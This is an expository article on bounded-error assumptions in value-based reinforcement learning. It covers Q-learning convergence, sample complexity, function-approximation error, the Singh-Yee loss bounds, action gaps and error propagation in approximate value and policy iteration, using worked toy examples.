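# Bounded-error assumptions in value-based reinforcement learning: what uniform approximation guarantees can and cannot justify

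## What does a value-based agent learn, and what is a bounded-error assumption?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning about choosing sequences of actions to maximize reward over time. Value-based methods estimate how much future reward each available action will bring, then take the action with the highest estimate. The best-known is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis. The deep Q-networks that Google DeepMind trained on Atari games in the 2010s are based on it.

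All of this works only if the estimates are correct or nearly so. For small problems, there are theorems under which the estimates become exact. Large problems fall outside those theorems, so many theoretical arguments assume that every estimate lies within some fixed distance ε of the true value. This bounded-error assumption is stronger than it sounds because it covers every state and every action, including those the agent has never tried.

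### A small decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each state-action pair, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action.

A skipper has two fishing grounds, one rich and one poor. Each day the skipper either stays and fishes or tries to sail to the other ground. Staying earns a reward of 1 at the rich ground and 0.5 at the poor one. Sailing earns nothing and, because of the weather, succeeds only one day in three. On the other days the boat ends up where it started.

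A value-based agent gives less weight to later rewards, multiplying each one by a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step, forever, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, such a stream is worth 1/(1−γ). This quantity, called the effective horizon, appears in nearly every bound in the subject.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value function V gives the expected discounted reward from each state, and its action-value function Q gives the same quantity after a particular first action. V* and Q* are the versions that belong to an optimal policy. For the skipper, Q* works out like this:

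| Ground and action | Reward today | Ground tomorrow | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, stay | 1 | rich | 10 |
| Rich, sail | 0 | poor with probability 1/3, otherwise rich | 8.25 |
| Poor, stay | 0.5 | poor | 7.25 |
| Poor, sail | 0 | rich with probability 1/3, otherwise poor | 7.5 |

A greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state. Being greedy with respect to Q* is optimal, so the skipper should stay at the rich ground and try to leave the poor one. A skipper who looked only at the day's catch would stay at the poor ground forever, for a discounted return of 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5 instead of 7.5. The action gap, which is the difference in true value between the best action and the next best, is only 0.25 at the poor ground. The greedy choice there flips if the estimate for staying is slightly more than 0.125 too high and the estimate for leaving is too low by the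 same amount.

### Why the Bellman operator shrinks the worst error

The numbers in the table hang together. Each entry equals today's reward plus the discounted value of the best action tomorrow. For sailing from the poor ground, that is 0.9 × (10/3 + 2 × 7.5/3) = 7.5. Used as an update rule, the same relation is the Bellman operator T, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

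Here s′ is the random next state and E is the average over it. Q* is the one function that T leaves unchanged.

Now measure the distance between two value functions by their largest absolute difference over all states and actions. This is the uniform error, or sup norm, written ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖. T shrinks it by a factor of at least γ. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the short proof. Apply T to both functions and look at any single pair. The rewards are the same and cancel, which leaves γ times the average difference between the best value under Q₁ and the best value under Q₂ at the next state. The maxima of two lists cannot lie further apart than the two entries that disagree most. So the difference is at most ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ wherever the boat lands, and the average over landing places is no larger. Therefore

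‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖.

The proof requires the error bound to hold wherever the boat lands, so the bound must cover the worst case. Bounding the average error over some set of states would not be enough, because the next state may have little weight in that average and a large error.

Setting Q₂ = Q* shows that each application of T multiplies the worst remaining error by at most γ. Value iteration applies T repeatedly. If the skipper starts with zeros everywhere, the uniform error is 10, then 9, then 8.1, and so on. Chen and colleagues bound the number of sweeps by the effective horizon times the logarithm of (initial error/target error). By this bound, about 46 sweeps are enough to reduce the skipper's error to 0.1, regardless of the number of states.

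In this example, the greedy policy is already correct after the fifth sweep, when the worst estimate is still off by 5.9. A small enough uniform error guarantees good decisions, but the agent can make good decisions long before the error is that small.

### Learning the table from experience

Value iteration requires the rewards and transition probabilities. Q-learning makes do with experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry per state-action pair. After it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it changes that one entry:

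Q(s, a) ← (1−α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The number α is the step size and the bracket is the target. The target contains an estimate, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose the skipper's table has 10 for the best action at the rich ground, 7 for the best action at the poor one, and 6 for sailing from the poor one. If the boat gets through, the target is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the weather turns it back, the target is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Over many days the targets average 7.2, the value T would assign, so each update is a noisy step towards TQ.

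Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1. Apart from bounded rewards, the theorem has these conditions:

- Every state-action pair has its own entry in a look-up table.
- The agent tries every pair infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes on successive visits are at least 0 and below 1, they add up to infinity, and their squares add up to a finite number.

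Step sizes that shrink like 1/n with the number of visits satisfy the last condition. The infinite sum lets an entry move as far as necessary from a bad initial guess, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise average out. A constant step size violates the condition because its squares sum to infinity. Watkins and Dayan acknowledged that requiring unlimited visits may seem strong, but pointed out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment under a weaker condition.

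Their proof uses a card game. Each card records one experience, and the cards are stacked in order on top of a bottom card that holds the initial guesses. To take an action, the player searches down from the top for a card with the matching state and action, then flips a coin whose chance of heads is that card's step size. On heads, the player receives the card's reward, moves to its next state, and continues with the cards below it. On tails, the player keeps searching down. Watkins and Dayan showed that the optimal values of this game with n experience cards are exactly the entries of the Q-learning table after n steps. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real process, so the table approaches Q*.

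Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, also gave a machine-checked proof of convergence using the proof assistant Lean 4, partly because several published convergence proofs in the field had turned out to be wrong. The conditions differ slightly from the 1992 ones. The agent follows one fixed policy under which every pair is reachable from every other and visits are not periodic. The step size depends on the overall time step t rather than on the number of visits to each pair, and falls like 1/(t+2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1.

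If every entry in a finite table converges to its value in Q*, the largest error converges to zero. So for any ε > 0, the whole table is eventually within ε of Q* and stays there. The bounded-error assumption is therefore a theorem for tables, but the theorem doesn't give the time at which the bound starts to hold.

### How long a table takes

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, supplied the date for an idealised setting, synchronous Q-learning, in which a simulator produces one fresh sample for every pair in every iteration. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ be at least 1/2, the target ε be at most 1, and the initial entries lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). With suitable step sizes, the uniform error is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ once the number of iterations T reaches the order of

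log⁴(T) · log(|S||A|T/δ) / ((1−γ)⁴ ε²).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Each iteration uses |S||A| samples, so the total is of order |S||A|/((1−γ)⁴ ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues have since extended the result to every ε up to 1/(1−γ), which is the largest error possible.

With 1,000 pairs, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, (1−γ)⁴ is 10⁻⁸, so the algorithm runs for 10⁸ iterations and uses 10¹¹ samples in total. Values can be as high as 100, so ε = 1 is an accuracy of 1% of the range. Reducing ε to 0.1 raises the total to 10¹³ samples. These totals leave out the theorem's unspecified constant and its logarithmic factors, whose product is around three million with natural logarithms, T = 10⁸ and δ = 0.05. The guarantees are for the worst case, so they don't predict how many samples an ordinary problem of that size would need.

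Still, a better proof could not lower the fourth power of the effective horizon. Li and colleagues built an MDP with four states and at most two actions on which Q-learning, started from zero with the usual step sizes, takes on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁴ ε²) iterations, up to logarithmic factors, to reduce its mean-square error to ε². As Chen and colleagues explain, an agent that first estimates the transition probabilities and then plans with them needs only the third power, which is the best any method can achieve. In the example, that is 10⁹ samples, a hundredth as many as for Q-learning.

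Q-learning's extra factor comes from the maximum in its target. The hard MDP has a state with two identical actions, each worth 75 when γ = 0.99. Their estimates are noisy, so the larger one tends to exceed the true value, and the update passes that excess on to other entries. Chen and colleagues' bound on underestimation is smaller than their bound on overestimation by the square root of the effective horizon, a factor of ten here. The errors within a symmetric bound of ±ε can therefore be heavily skewed toward overestimation.

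Step sizes matter more than one would expect from the convergence theorem. The 1/n schedule satisfies every condition in Watkins and Dayan, but the finite-sample bound that Li and colleagues list for it, from Even-Dar and Mansour, contains an extra factor of 2^(1/(1−γ)), which is about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99.

A real agent follows a single path through the environment rather than getting a fresh sample of every pair at each step. Li and colleagues' leading term then has 1/μ in place of |S||A|, where μ is the long-run frequency of the rarest pair. If the rarest of the 1,000 pairs comes up once in a million steps, the term rises from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴. Most agents also change their behaviour as they learn. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) covers an agent that mixes uniformly random actions with a preference for those it currently values most. The number of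 samples it needs for an expected uniform error of ε also grows as 1/ε².

### From tables to function approximation

A problem with a thousand pairs is a toy problem. Ten sensor readings with a hundred levels each make 10²⁰ states, more than any agent could visit. A table also never generalises, because updating one entry leaves the entries for nearly identical states unchanged.

The usual remedy is function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters, such as a linear model or a neural network. The set of value functions that the formula can produce is its function class. An update after one experience now also shifts the estimates for many other state-action pairs. This is intended, but the convergence theorems for tables no longer apply. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists the absence of global convergence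 guarantees outside tables among the practical weaknesses of these algorithms. Watkins and Dayan had already warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

The skipper's problem shows how a restricted class limits accuracy. Suppose the formula adds a score for the ground to a score for the action. The value of staying minus the value of sailing must then be the same at both grounds. Under Q*, this difference is 1.75 at the rich ground and -0.25 at the poor one, a mismatch of 2. The best additive fit spreads the mismatch evenly over the four entries, so each is wrong by 0.5, and no amount of data or computing can make the largest error smaller than that.

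Limits of the class are one source of error, and there are two others. Suppose a round of learning starts from the estimate Qₖ and aims at TQₖ. Let g be the function in the class nearest to TQₖ, let h be the function in the class that best fits the round's data, and let Qₖ₊₁ be what the training procedure actually returns. By the triangle inequality,

‖Qₖ₊₁ − TQₖ‖ ≤ ‖g − TQₖ‖ + ‖h − g‖ + ‖Qₖ₊₁ − h‖.

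The terms on the right are, in order, the errors from representation, finite samples and imperfect optimisation. A richer function class reduces the representation error but usually needs more data. Longer or better training reduces the optimisation error.

More data of the same kind may not eliminate the finite-sample term, because training normally minimises the average error over the data, while the inequality concerns the worst error anywhere. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of guarantees that hold with high probability, therefore treats data coverage as a separate component when an agent learns from a fixed dataset using a function class that does not contain the true function. Steier adds that the field still lacks a sharp account of how approximation, estimation and coverage trade off.

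Average error can be much smaller than uniform error. If sailing from the poor ground makes up 1 per cent of the skipper's data and the other three state-action pairs make up 33 per cent each, a least-squares additive fit to the true values has an average error of 0.07 and a uniform error of 1.83.

### Three different errors

The bounded-error assumption can now be put exactly. For a learned action-value function Q̂, it is the premise that

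|Q̂(s, a) − Q*(s, a)| ≤ ε for every state s and every action a.

This ε is the final error, meaning the error of the finished estimate. Two other quantities are often used in its place. The per-round error η is the largest value of ‖Qₖ₊₁ − TQₖ‖ over the rounds of learning, so it measures how closely each round's estimate matches that round's target. The representation error ζ is the smallest uniform distance between Q* and any function in the class. If ζ is zero, the class contains the true value function, a property called realizability.

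People often confuse the three, but the skipper's problem shows how much they can differ. Suppose the only difficulty is the restriction to the additive class. The learner knows the rewards and probabilities exactly, computes TQₖ without noise, and replaces it in each round with the nearest additive function. Starting from zeros, the estimates settle at the values in the last column.

| Ground and action | Q* | Nearest additive function to Q* | Result of repeated rounds |
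|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, stay | 10 | 9.5 | 7.81 |
| Rich, sail | 8.25 | 8.75 | 7.06 |
| Poor, stay | 7.25 | 7.75 | 7.19 |
| Poor, sail | 7.5 | 7 | 6.44 |
| Largest error | | ζ = 0.5 | ε = 2.19 |

Each round's estimate is within η ≤ 0.22 of its target, and the class contains a function within 0.5 of the truth, yet the final estimate is wrong by 2.19. There was no noise or failed optimisation. The small errors from each round accumulated through bootstrapping.

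The only inequality that always holds is ζ ≤ ε, because the finished estimate is itself a member of the class. This bounds ε from below, so it cannot show that ε is small. The theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function concerns ζ. A low regression loss in each round of training is only weak evidence about η, because the loss is an average. Assuming that the values are within ε because networks are good approximators is unjustified, since a small ζ does not imply a small ε.

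A small ζ also does not guarantee a small η. For η to stay small, the class must closely approximate TQ for every Q that arises during training, as well as Q*. Ideally, the class is Bellman complete, meaning that applying T to any function in the class gives a function in the class. Steier says this property can rarely be checked in practice.

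## How much reward can an agent lose when every value estimate is slightly wrong?

Suppose the bounded-error assumption holds for a finished estimate, and the agent acts greedily on that estimate from now on. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors of this kind could still lead to arbitrarily bad performance. They proved that the damage has a limit. The performance loss is the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the policy the agent follows, and their theorem bounds it in every state:

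- If the agent has an estimate of Q* with uniform error ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ).
- If the agent has an estimate of V* with uniform error ε, knows the rewards and transition probabilities, and picks actions by looking one step ahead, the loss is at most 2γε/(1−γ).

The second bound is smaller by a factor of γ than the one in Dimitri Bertsekas's 1987 textbook on dynamic programming. Singh and Yee wanted to bring Bertsekas's bound to the attention of machine learning researchers.

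### The proof

The argument for Q is the shorter one. There are finitely many states, so one of them has the largest loss. Call it z and its loss L. Let a be an optimal action at z, and b the action the agent actually takes. The agent prefers b, so Q̂(z, b) is at least as large as Q̂(z, a). Each estimate is within ε of the truth, which gives

Q*(z, b) ≥ Q̂(z, b) − ε ≥ Q̂(z, a) − ε ≥ Q*(z, a) − 2ε.

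So if the agent took b once and behaved optimally ever after, it would lose at most 2ε. Of course, it doesn't behave optimally ever after. It lands in some state y and loses a further L(y) from there, which counts for γL(y) because it comes a step later. But z is the state with the largest loss, so L(y) ≤ L wherever the agent lands. Therefore

L ≤ 2ε + γL, and so L ≤ 2ε/(1−γ).

The factor of 2 comes from the two estimates involved in a wrong choice, one too low for the best action and one too high for the action taken. If all the errors were overestimates between 0 and ε, the same derivation would give a bound of ε/(1−γ). The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears because the agent can repeat the mistake at every step.

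When the agent has an estimate V̂ of V, it computes r(s, a) + γE[V̂(s′)] for each action. The rewards are exact and the discount multiplies any error in V̂ by γ, so these action values are within γε of the true values. Replacing ε with γε gives the second bound.

Rawat splits the loss into the same two parts, policy mismatch (the cost of the wrong action now) and value propagation (the loss carried over from later states). Applying the split again at each later state gives an exact formula for the loss from any starting state s:

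V*(s) − V^π(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ · (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, π(sₜ))) ],

where π is the agent's policy, sₜ is the state after t steps, and the sum runs over all t from 0. Each term is the cost of one decision, judged as if all later decisions were optimal.

In the skipper example, the best additive fit to Q* has an error of 0.5 in every entry and ranks staying at the poor ground above leaving, so a skipper who trusts it stays. Each day of staying loses 0.25, the action gap at the poor ground. Over an effective horizon of 10, the loss adds up to 2.5, so the skipper gets 5 instead of the optimal 7.5. The theorem's upper bound on the loss is 10. At the rich ground the same estimates lead to the right choice, so a skipper who starts there loses nothing.

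### A case where the bound is exact

A gap between 2.5 and 10 might suggest that a cleverer proof could improve the theorem. It couldn't, at least not without further assumptions.

Suppose a problem has a single state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. With γ = 0.99, the true Q value of the first action is 100. The second action's is 0.99 × 100 = 99, because the agent can take it once and then switch to the first. If the first estimate is 0.5 too low and the second is 0.5 too high, both are 99.5, and an agent that breaks the tie in favor of the second action takes it forever. It earns 0 instead of 100, and this loss equals the theorem's bound of 2 × 0.5/0.01 = 100. Errors of 0.501 would make the agent strictly prefer the second action, so the same loss can occur without a tie.

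An agent that knew the rewards could not make this mistake, because both actions lead to the same state and any estimate of V ranks them correctly. The bound for V can also be reached exactly with just two states, although the online chapter *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) calls it quite likely loose. Suppose the good state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and in the bad state the agent can either wait or move to the good state, with a reward of 0 for either action. The true values are 100 for the good state and 99 for the bad one. Errors of 0.5 in opposite directions make both estimates 99.5. Moving then looks no better than waiting, and an agent that waits forever loses 99, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.99 × 0.5/0.01.

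An error of 0.5 is half a per cent of the value in these examples. At γ = 0.999 the values are 1,000 and 999, and an error of a twentieth of a per cent would have the same effect. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1−γ), so the bound for Q is informative only when ε is below 1/2. This threshold stays at half of the maximum one-step reward even as the estimates grow with the horizon. Rawat expresses the bound for V in percentages, and a value error of 1 per cent allows a policy error of up to 198 per cent, which is too loose to guarantee anything.

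For Q-learning on a table with 1,000 entries and γ = 0.99, the leading term in the sample size was 10¹¹ for ε = 1. At that accuracy, the theorem's bound on the loss is 200, but the largest possible loss in this problem is 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 with this theorem, ε has to be 0.05, which raises the leading term to 4 × 10¹³ samples.

The worst case occurs only if the errors favour the wrong action over the right one in every state the agent keeps visiting. Baxter and Bartlett (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, concluded that even accurate value functions can generate bad greedy policies when the discount factor is close to 1. They also pointed out that a function class with no accurate value function may still contain one whose greedy policy is optimal, because only the ordering of the options in each state matters. If the skipper doubles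 every entry in the true table, the uniform error is 10 but no decision changes.

### When the greedy policy is exactly optimal

The agent loses no reward if the error is small enough to leave a best action ranked first. The first half of the proof shows that the action the agent takes is never more than 2ε worse than the best one, so the greedy policy is exactly optimal if the action gap is above 2ε in every state. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (2020) defines this gap as the smallest difference in value between the best actions and the rest, so ties for best don't violate the condition.

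For the skipper, whose smallest gap is 0.25, the loss bound at ε = 0.12 is still 2.4, although the true loss is zero.

The condition is also useful when the error is random. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) uses it to bound the probability of a wrong policy. The greedy policy can be wrong only if the uniform error reaches half the gap, which happens with probability at most 2/gap times the expected error. With an expected error of 0.01, the skipper's policy has at most an 8 per cent chance of being wrong.

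A positive gap can also replace other assumptions, such as Bellman completeness. *Going Beyond Linear RL* (2021) considers a neural network class that contains Q* but need not be Bellman complete. With a positive gap, an algorithm can learn the optimal policy from a polynomial number of samples, because it only has to recover the network to within a quarter of the gap. It still has to achieve that precision uniformly over all the relevant state-action pairs.

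### How small the gaps are

However, the gaps between action values are often tiny, because the agent can make up for a single poor action at the next step. Suppose a machine earns 1 per second while it works and nothing while it idles, with a discount chosen so that working all the time is worth 100. Its controller chooses between working and idling a fixed number of times per second. Increasing that number leaves the task unchanged but shrinks the gap, because each decision to idle then loses less reward.

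| Decisions per second | γ per decision | Value of always working | Action gap | Error must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 0.99983 | 100 | 0.017 | 0.008 |

At 60 decisions per second, the estimates must be accurate to better than one part in ten thousand. If the errors are even slightly larger, the machine may idle forever and lose the full reward of 100.

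Distant rewards make the condition harder to satisfy. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and receives a reward of 1 at the end, with γ = 0.99. At every step it can go forward or wait. Waiting once delays the reward by a step, so the gap between the two actions' values is 1 per cent of the state's value. One step from the end, the value is 1 and the gap is 0.01. At 500 steps from the end, the value is about 0.0066 and the gap about 0.000066. To satisfy the condition everywhere in a corridor of that length, the uniform error has to be below 0.000033, in a problem whose values go up to 1. An agent that waits forever 500 steps from the end loses only 0.0066, but it never arrives. Singh and Yee warned that a small loss need not mean the agent comes close to succeeding at the task.

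With continuous states, the condition usually fails. Suppose a robot moves along a track with identical chargers at both ends. At the midpoint, going left and going right are equally good. Left of the midpoint, going left is better, but if the values vary continuously with position, the gap between the two actions' values shrinks to zero as the robot nears the midpoint. No positive error is therefore small enough to satisfy the condition at every state.

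The agent loses little reward from mistakes near the middle of the track, though. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that a wrong choice loses more reward when the gap is large, but is also less likely. The paper therefore describes a problem by how its gaps are distributed over the states instead of by the smallest one. This helps because a decision can only go wrong in a state where some non-optimal action is within 2ε of the best. By the exact formula for the loss, the agent then loses at most 2ε times the discounted number of visits to such states. If they account for only a twentieth of its discounted visits, the bound falls to a twentieth of 2ε/(1−γ).

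"Cheap" refers to a single decision, however. The idling machine makes a cheap mistake each time, and it makes the mistake at every step.

When actions are continuous as well, there is no next-best action to measure a gap against. A heater that should run at 40 per cent of full power could also run at 40.1 per cent. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) replaces the gap with the rate at which value falls as the action moves away from the best one. Suppose an action at distance d from the best loses at least g·d² in value, and the estimate's error changes by at most Λ·d between the two actions. The greedy action has an estimated value at least as high as the best action's, so the loss cannot exceed the change in error, which is at most Λ·d. Then g·d² ≤ Λ·d, so d ≤ Λ/g and the loss is at most Λ²/g. With g = 1 and Λ = 0.1, a greedy decision loses at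 most 0.01. The general limit of 2ε still applies when it is smaller. When an estimate's errors are similar for neighbouring actions, a greedy decision therefore loses much less than the uniform error suggests.

Small gaps also slow learning. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies an agent that deliberately overestimates uncertain actions so that it will try them. The paper bounds the overestimation at the agent's first suboptimal step in each episode, summed over episodes. One term in this bound is inversely proportional to the smallest gap.

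### Approximate rewards and approximate choices

The bound for V assumes that the agent knows the expected rewards exactly. If it knows each one only to within β, the action values it computes by looking ahead are within γε + β of the truth, and the same proof gives Singh and Yee's corollary:

loss ≤ (2γε + 2β)/(1−γ).

Reward errors are as damaging as value errors, and they can cause a loss even when the value estimates are perfect. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0, reward errors of 0.05 allow a loss of 10.

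The agent may also fail to find the action with the highest estimate, for instance because there are too many actions to check. *Upper bounds on policy loss* shows that if the chosen action's estimated value is always within κ of the highest, the bound increases by κ/(1−γ). The κ is not doubled because the shortfall applies only to the chosen action.

### Worst-case objectives

So far the agent has maximized its average reward. People don't always want this, since a good average can include some very bad outcomes. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) proposed a version of Q-learning that minimizes the worst-case total cost. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extended the analysis of performance loss to worst-case objectives.

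Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, formulate the worst-case model by replacing the average over next states with a minimum over those with positive probability. For the skipper, the worst outcome of trying to leave the poor ground is that the weather turns the boat back every day, forever. Staying is then worth 5 and trying to leave is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so a skipper who plans for the worst stays. When the objective was the average, staying was the mistake that lost the skipper 2.5.

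The worst-case objective changes the best policy, but the same proof works. The first half compares two action values, and the comparison doesn't depend on how the next state is chosen. The second half requires that if the agent loses at most L in every possible next state, the average or minimum over those states also falls by at most L. This holds for the minimum because lowering every number in a list by at most L lowers the smallest by at most L. The bounds are therefore still 2ε/(1−γ) and 2γε/(1−γ), with ε now measured against the worst-case values.

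Littman and Szepesvári call an operation with this property a non-expansion. Medians and fixed-weight averages are non-expansions, but Boltzmann-weighted averages, whose weights depend on the values being averaged, are not.

The same reasoning covers objectives that give bad outcomes extra weight but don't consider only the worst one. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) proves the 2γε/(1−γ) bound for entropic risk, which sets the extra weight with an exponential function. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves it for a broader family of risk measures. Like Singh and Yee's proof, the entropic proof starts from the state with the largest loss. It uses two properties that together make the risk measure a non-expansion: improving every outcome never lowers the score, and adding a constant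 to every outcome adds the same constant to the score.

### What the theorem takes as given

Singh and Yee describe their result as a guarantee that rewards will not be far from optimal if the approximation is good, the agent follows the greedy policy, and the discount factor is not too close to 1. They interpret the bound to mean that the greedy policy does no worse than a policy that loses reward of about twice the approximation error at each step.

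The designer can choose the policy and the discount factor, but a good approximation has to come from training, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Nobody can compute ε for a trained agent without knowing the optimal values, which are unknown, although the Bellman residual gives an upper bound. Singh and Yee wrote that there were few theoretical guarantees that learning without a look-up table would produce good approximations. Other researchers had told them informally that it could be quite difficult to get such learning to work with common function approximators.

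## What happens when an error enters at every round of learning?

Singh and Yee's theorem applies to a finished estimate. Training produces that estimate over many rounds, and small errors can build up through bootstrapping, as they did for the skipper restricted to additive estimates. This build-up has a limit, but the guarantee is much weaker because the bound on the loss grows with the square of the effective horizon.

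Two algorithms serve as the standard models of such training. Approximate value iteration applies the Bellman operator repeatedly and makes an error each time:

Vₖ₊₁ = TVₖ + eₖ₊₁, where |eₖ₊₁(s)| ≤ η in every state s.

Here T gives each state the value of its best action, looking one step ahead. In each round, approximate policy iteration estimates the value function of the current policy πₖ to within η, then uses the greedy policy for that estimate as πₖ₊₁.

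### From per-round error to performance loss

T leaves V* unchanged and shrinks distances by a factor of at least γ, so one round of approximate value iteration gives

‖Vₖ₊₁ − V*‖ ≤ ‖TVₖ − TV*‖ + η ≤ γ‖Vₖ − V*‖ + η.

Over k rounds, this becomes

‖Vₖ − V*‖ ≤ γᵏ‖V₀ − V*‖ + η(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹).

As the rounds continue, the influence of the initial guess V₀ shrinks to zero and the geometric series approaches 1/(1−γ). In the limit, the final error ε is at most η/(1−γ), which is 100η at γ = 0.99.

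The same argument works for Q, and the skipper's example reaches the limit exactly. Once the estimates have settled, every round sets the value of staying at the rich ground 0.219 below its target. That target is today's reward plus 0.9 times the same entry, so the entry carries 0.9 of its error into the next round. The final error in the skipper's table is therefore 0.219/(1−0.9) = 2.19.

For a finished estimate of V, the loss is at most 2γε/(1−γ). Substituting ε = η/(1−γ) gives the bound for approximate value iteration after many rounds:

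loss ≤ 2γη/(1−γ)².

Approximate policy iteration has the same bound. With an inexact estimate, the greedy step can make the policy worse, but by no more than 2γη/(1−γ) in any state. Let Lₖ be the loss of πₖ in its worst state. The proof by Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, implies that

Lₖ₊₁ ≤ γLₖ + 2γη/(1−γ),

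and summing the series contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ). If the policies stop changing, the bound improves to 2γη/(1−γ), according to *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In general they need not stop changing.

The extra factor makes a large difference. The last column of this table assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than the effective horizon.

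| γ | Effective horizon | Bound on loss, per unit of final error ε | Bound on loss, per unit of per-round error η | Bound is uninformative once η exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 | 180 | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 19,800 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,998 | 1,998,000 | 0.0005 |

At γ = 0.99, values lie between 0 and 100, so a per-round error η of 0.005 is one part in 20,000 of the range. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, η can be at most about 0.0005. For a finished estimate, the bound stays informative up to an error of about 0.5 at any horizon, but when an error enters at every round, the limit on η shrinks in proportion to 1−γ. These figures assume η is fixed, although function approximation can make it grow from round to round.

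### A chain on which the bound is exact

The bound is tight, even though its derivation combines two worst cases. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave an example in their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* in which approximate policy iteration reaches the bound. Scherrer and Lesner showed that approximate value iteration reaches it on the same example.

The states form a chain numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 gives a reward of 0 forever. In every other state i, the agent can move to state i−1 for a reward of 0, or stay where it is for a negative reward of

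rᵢ = −2η(γ + γ² + … + γⁱ⁻¹).

Moving is always optimal, so V* is 0 everywhere, and learning starts from these correct values. In round k, the error is −η at state k, +η at state k+1, and zero everywhere else.

After the first round, the estimate is −η for state 1 and +η for state 2. An agent at state 2 that looks one step ahead values moving at −γη. It values staying at r₂ + γη = −2γη + γη, which is also −γη. The two actions tie, so a greedy agent may stay.

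In the second round, the update carries both errors one state up the chain, because state 2 takes its value from state 1 and state 3 takes its value from state 2. Each error is multiplied by γ, and then the new errors are added. The estimate is now −(1+γ)η at state 2 and +(1+γ)η at state 3. The penalty for staying is larger at state 3, by just enough that staying again ties with moving. After k rounds, the two errors are at states k and k+1, and each has size (1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹)η.

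With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.005, the numbers are as follows.

| Rounds | State with the tie | Size of the two errors | Reward for staying there | Loss from staying forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.005 | −0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.048 | −0.095 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.317 | −0.628 | 62.8 |
| 500 | 501 | 0.497 | −0.983 | 98.3 |
| Limit | | 0.5 | −0.99 | 99 |

The limiting loss of 99 is exactly 19,800 × 0.005, though no single round contributed an error of more than 0.005. The agent also lost 99 in the two-state example for a finished estimate, but there the errors were 0.5, in opposite directions at neighbouring states.

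*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2018) uses a still simpler chain, with only one decision, at its far end. A single negative error travels up the chain and grows until it hides the penalty for staying. The paper also replaces the largest error in the bound with the difference between the highest and lowest errors. An error that is the same in every state is harmless because adding a constant to all the estimates changes no decision.

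### Cycling through recent policies

In the original chain, the newest policy is wrong in only one state. Nearly all the loss comes from repeating that mistake forever.

Scherrer and Lesner therefore propose keeping the last m policies and cycling through them. The agent takes one action from each policy, from newest to oldest, and then starts again with the newest. This makes the agent's overall policy non-stationary, meaning that the action depends on the time as well as the state. The proposal is surprising, since every such problem has an optimal policy that is stationary. For value iteration, training stays the same, and only the way the agent uses its results changes.

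Suppose the agent is at state 501 of the chain after 500 rounds. The newest policy makes it stay there, which loses 0.98. The policy from the round before makes the mistake only at state 500, so it moves the agent from 501 to 500. The policy from the round before that makes the mistake only at state 499, so it moves the agent on from 500. After the first step, the agent is always one state away from the current policy's mistake, so it loses 0.98 once instead of 98.3 in total.

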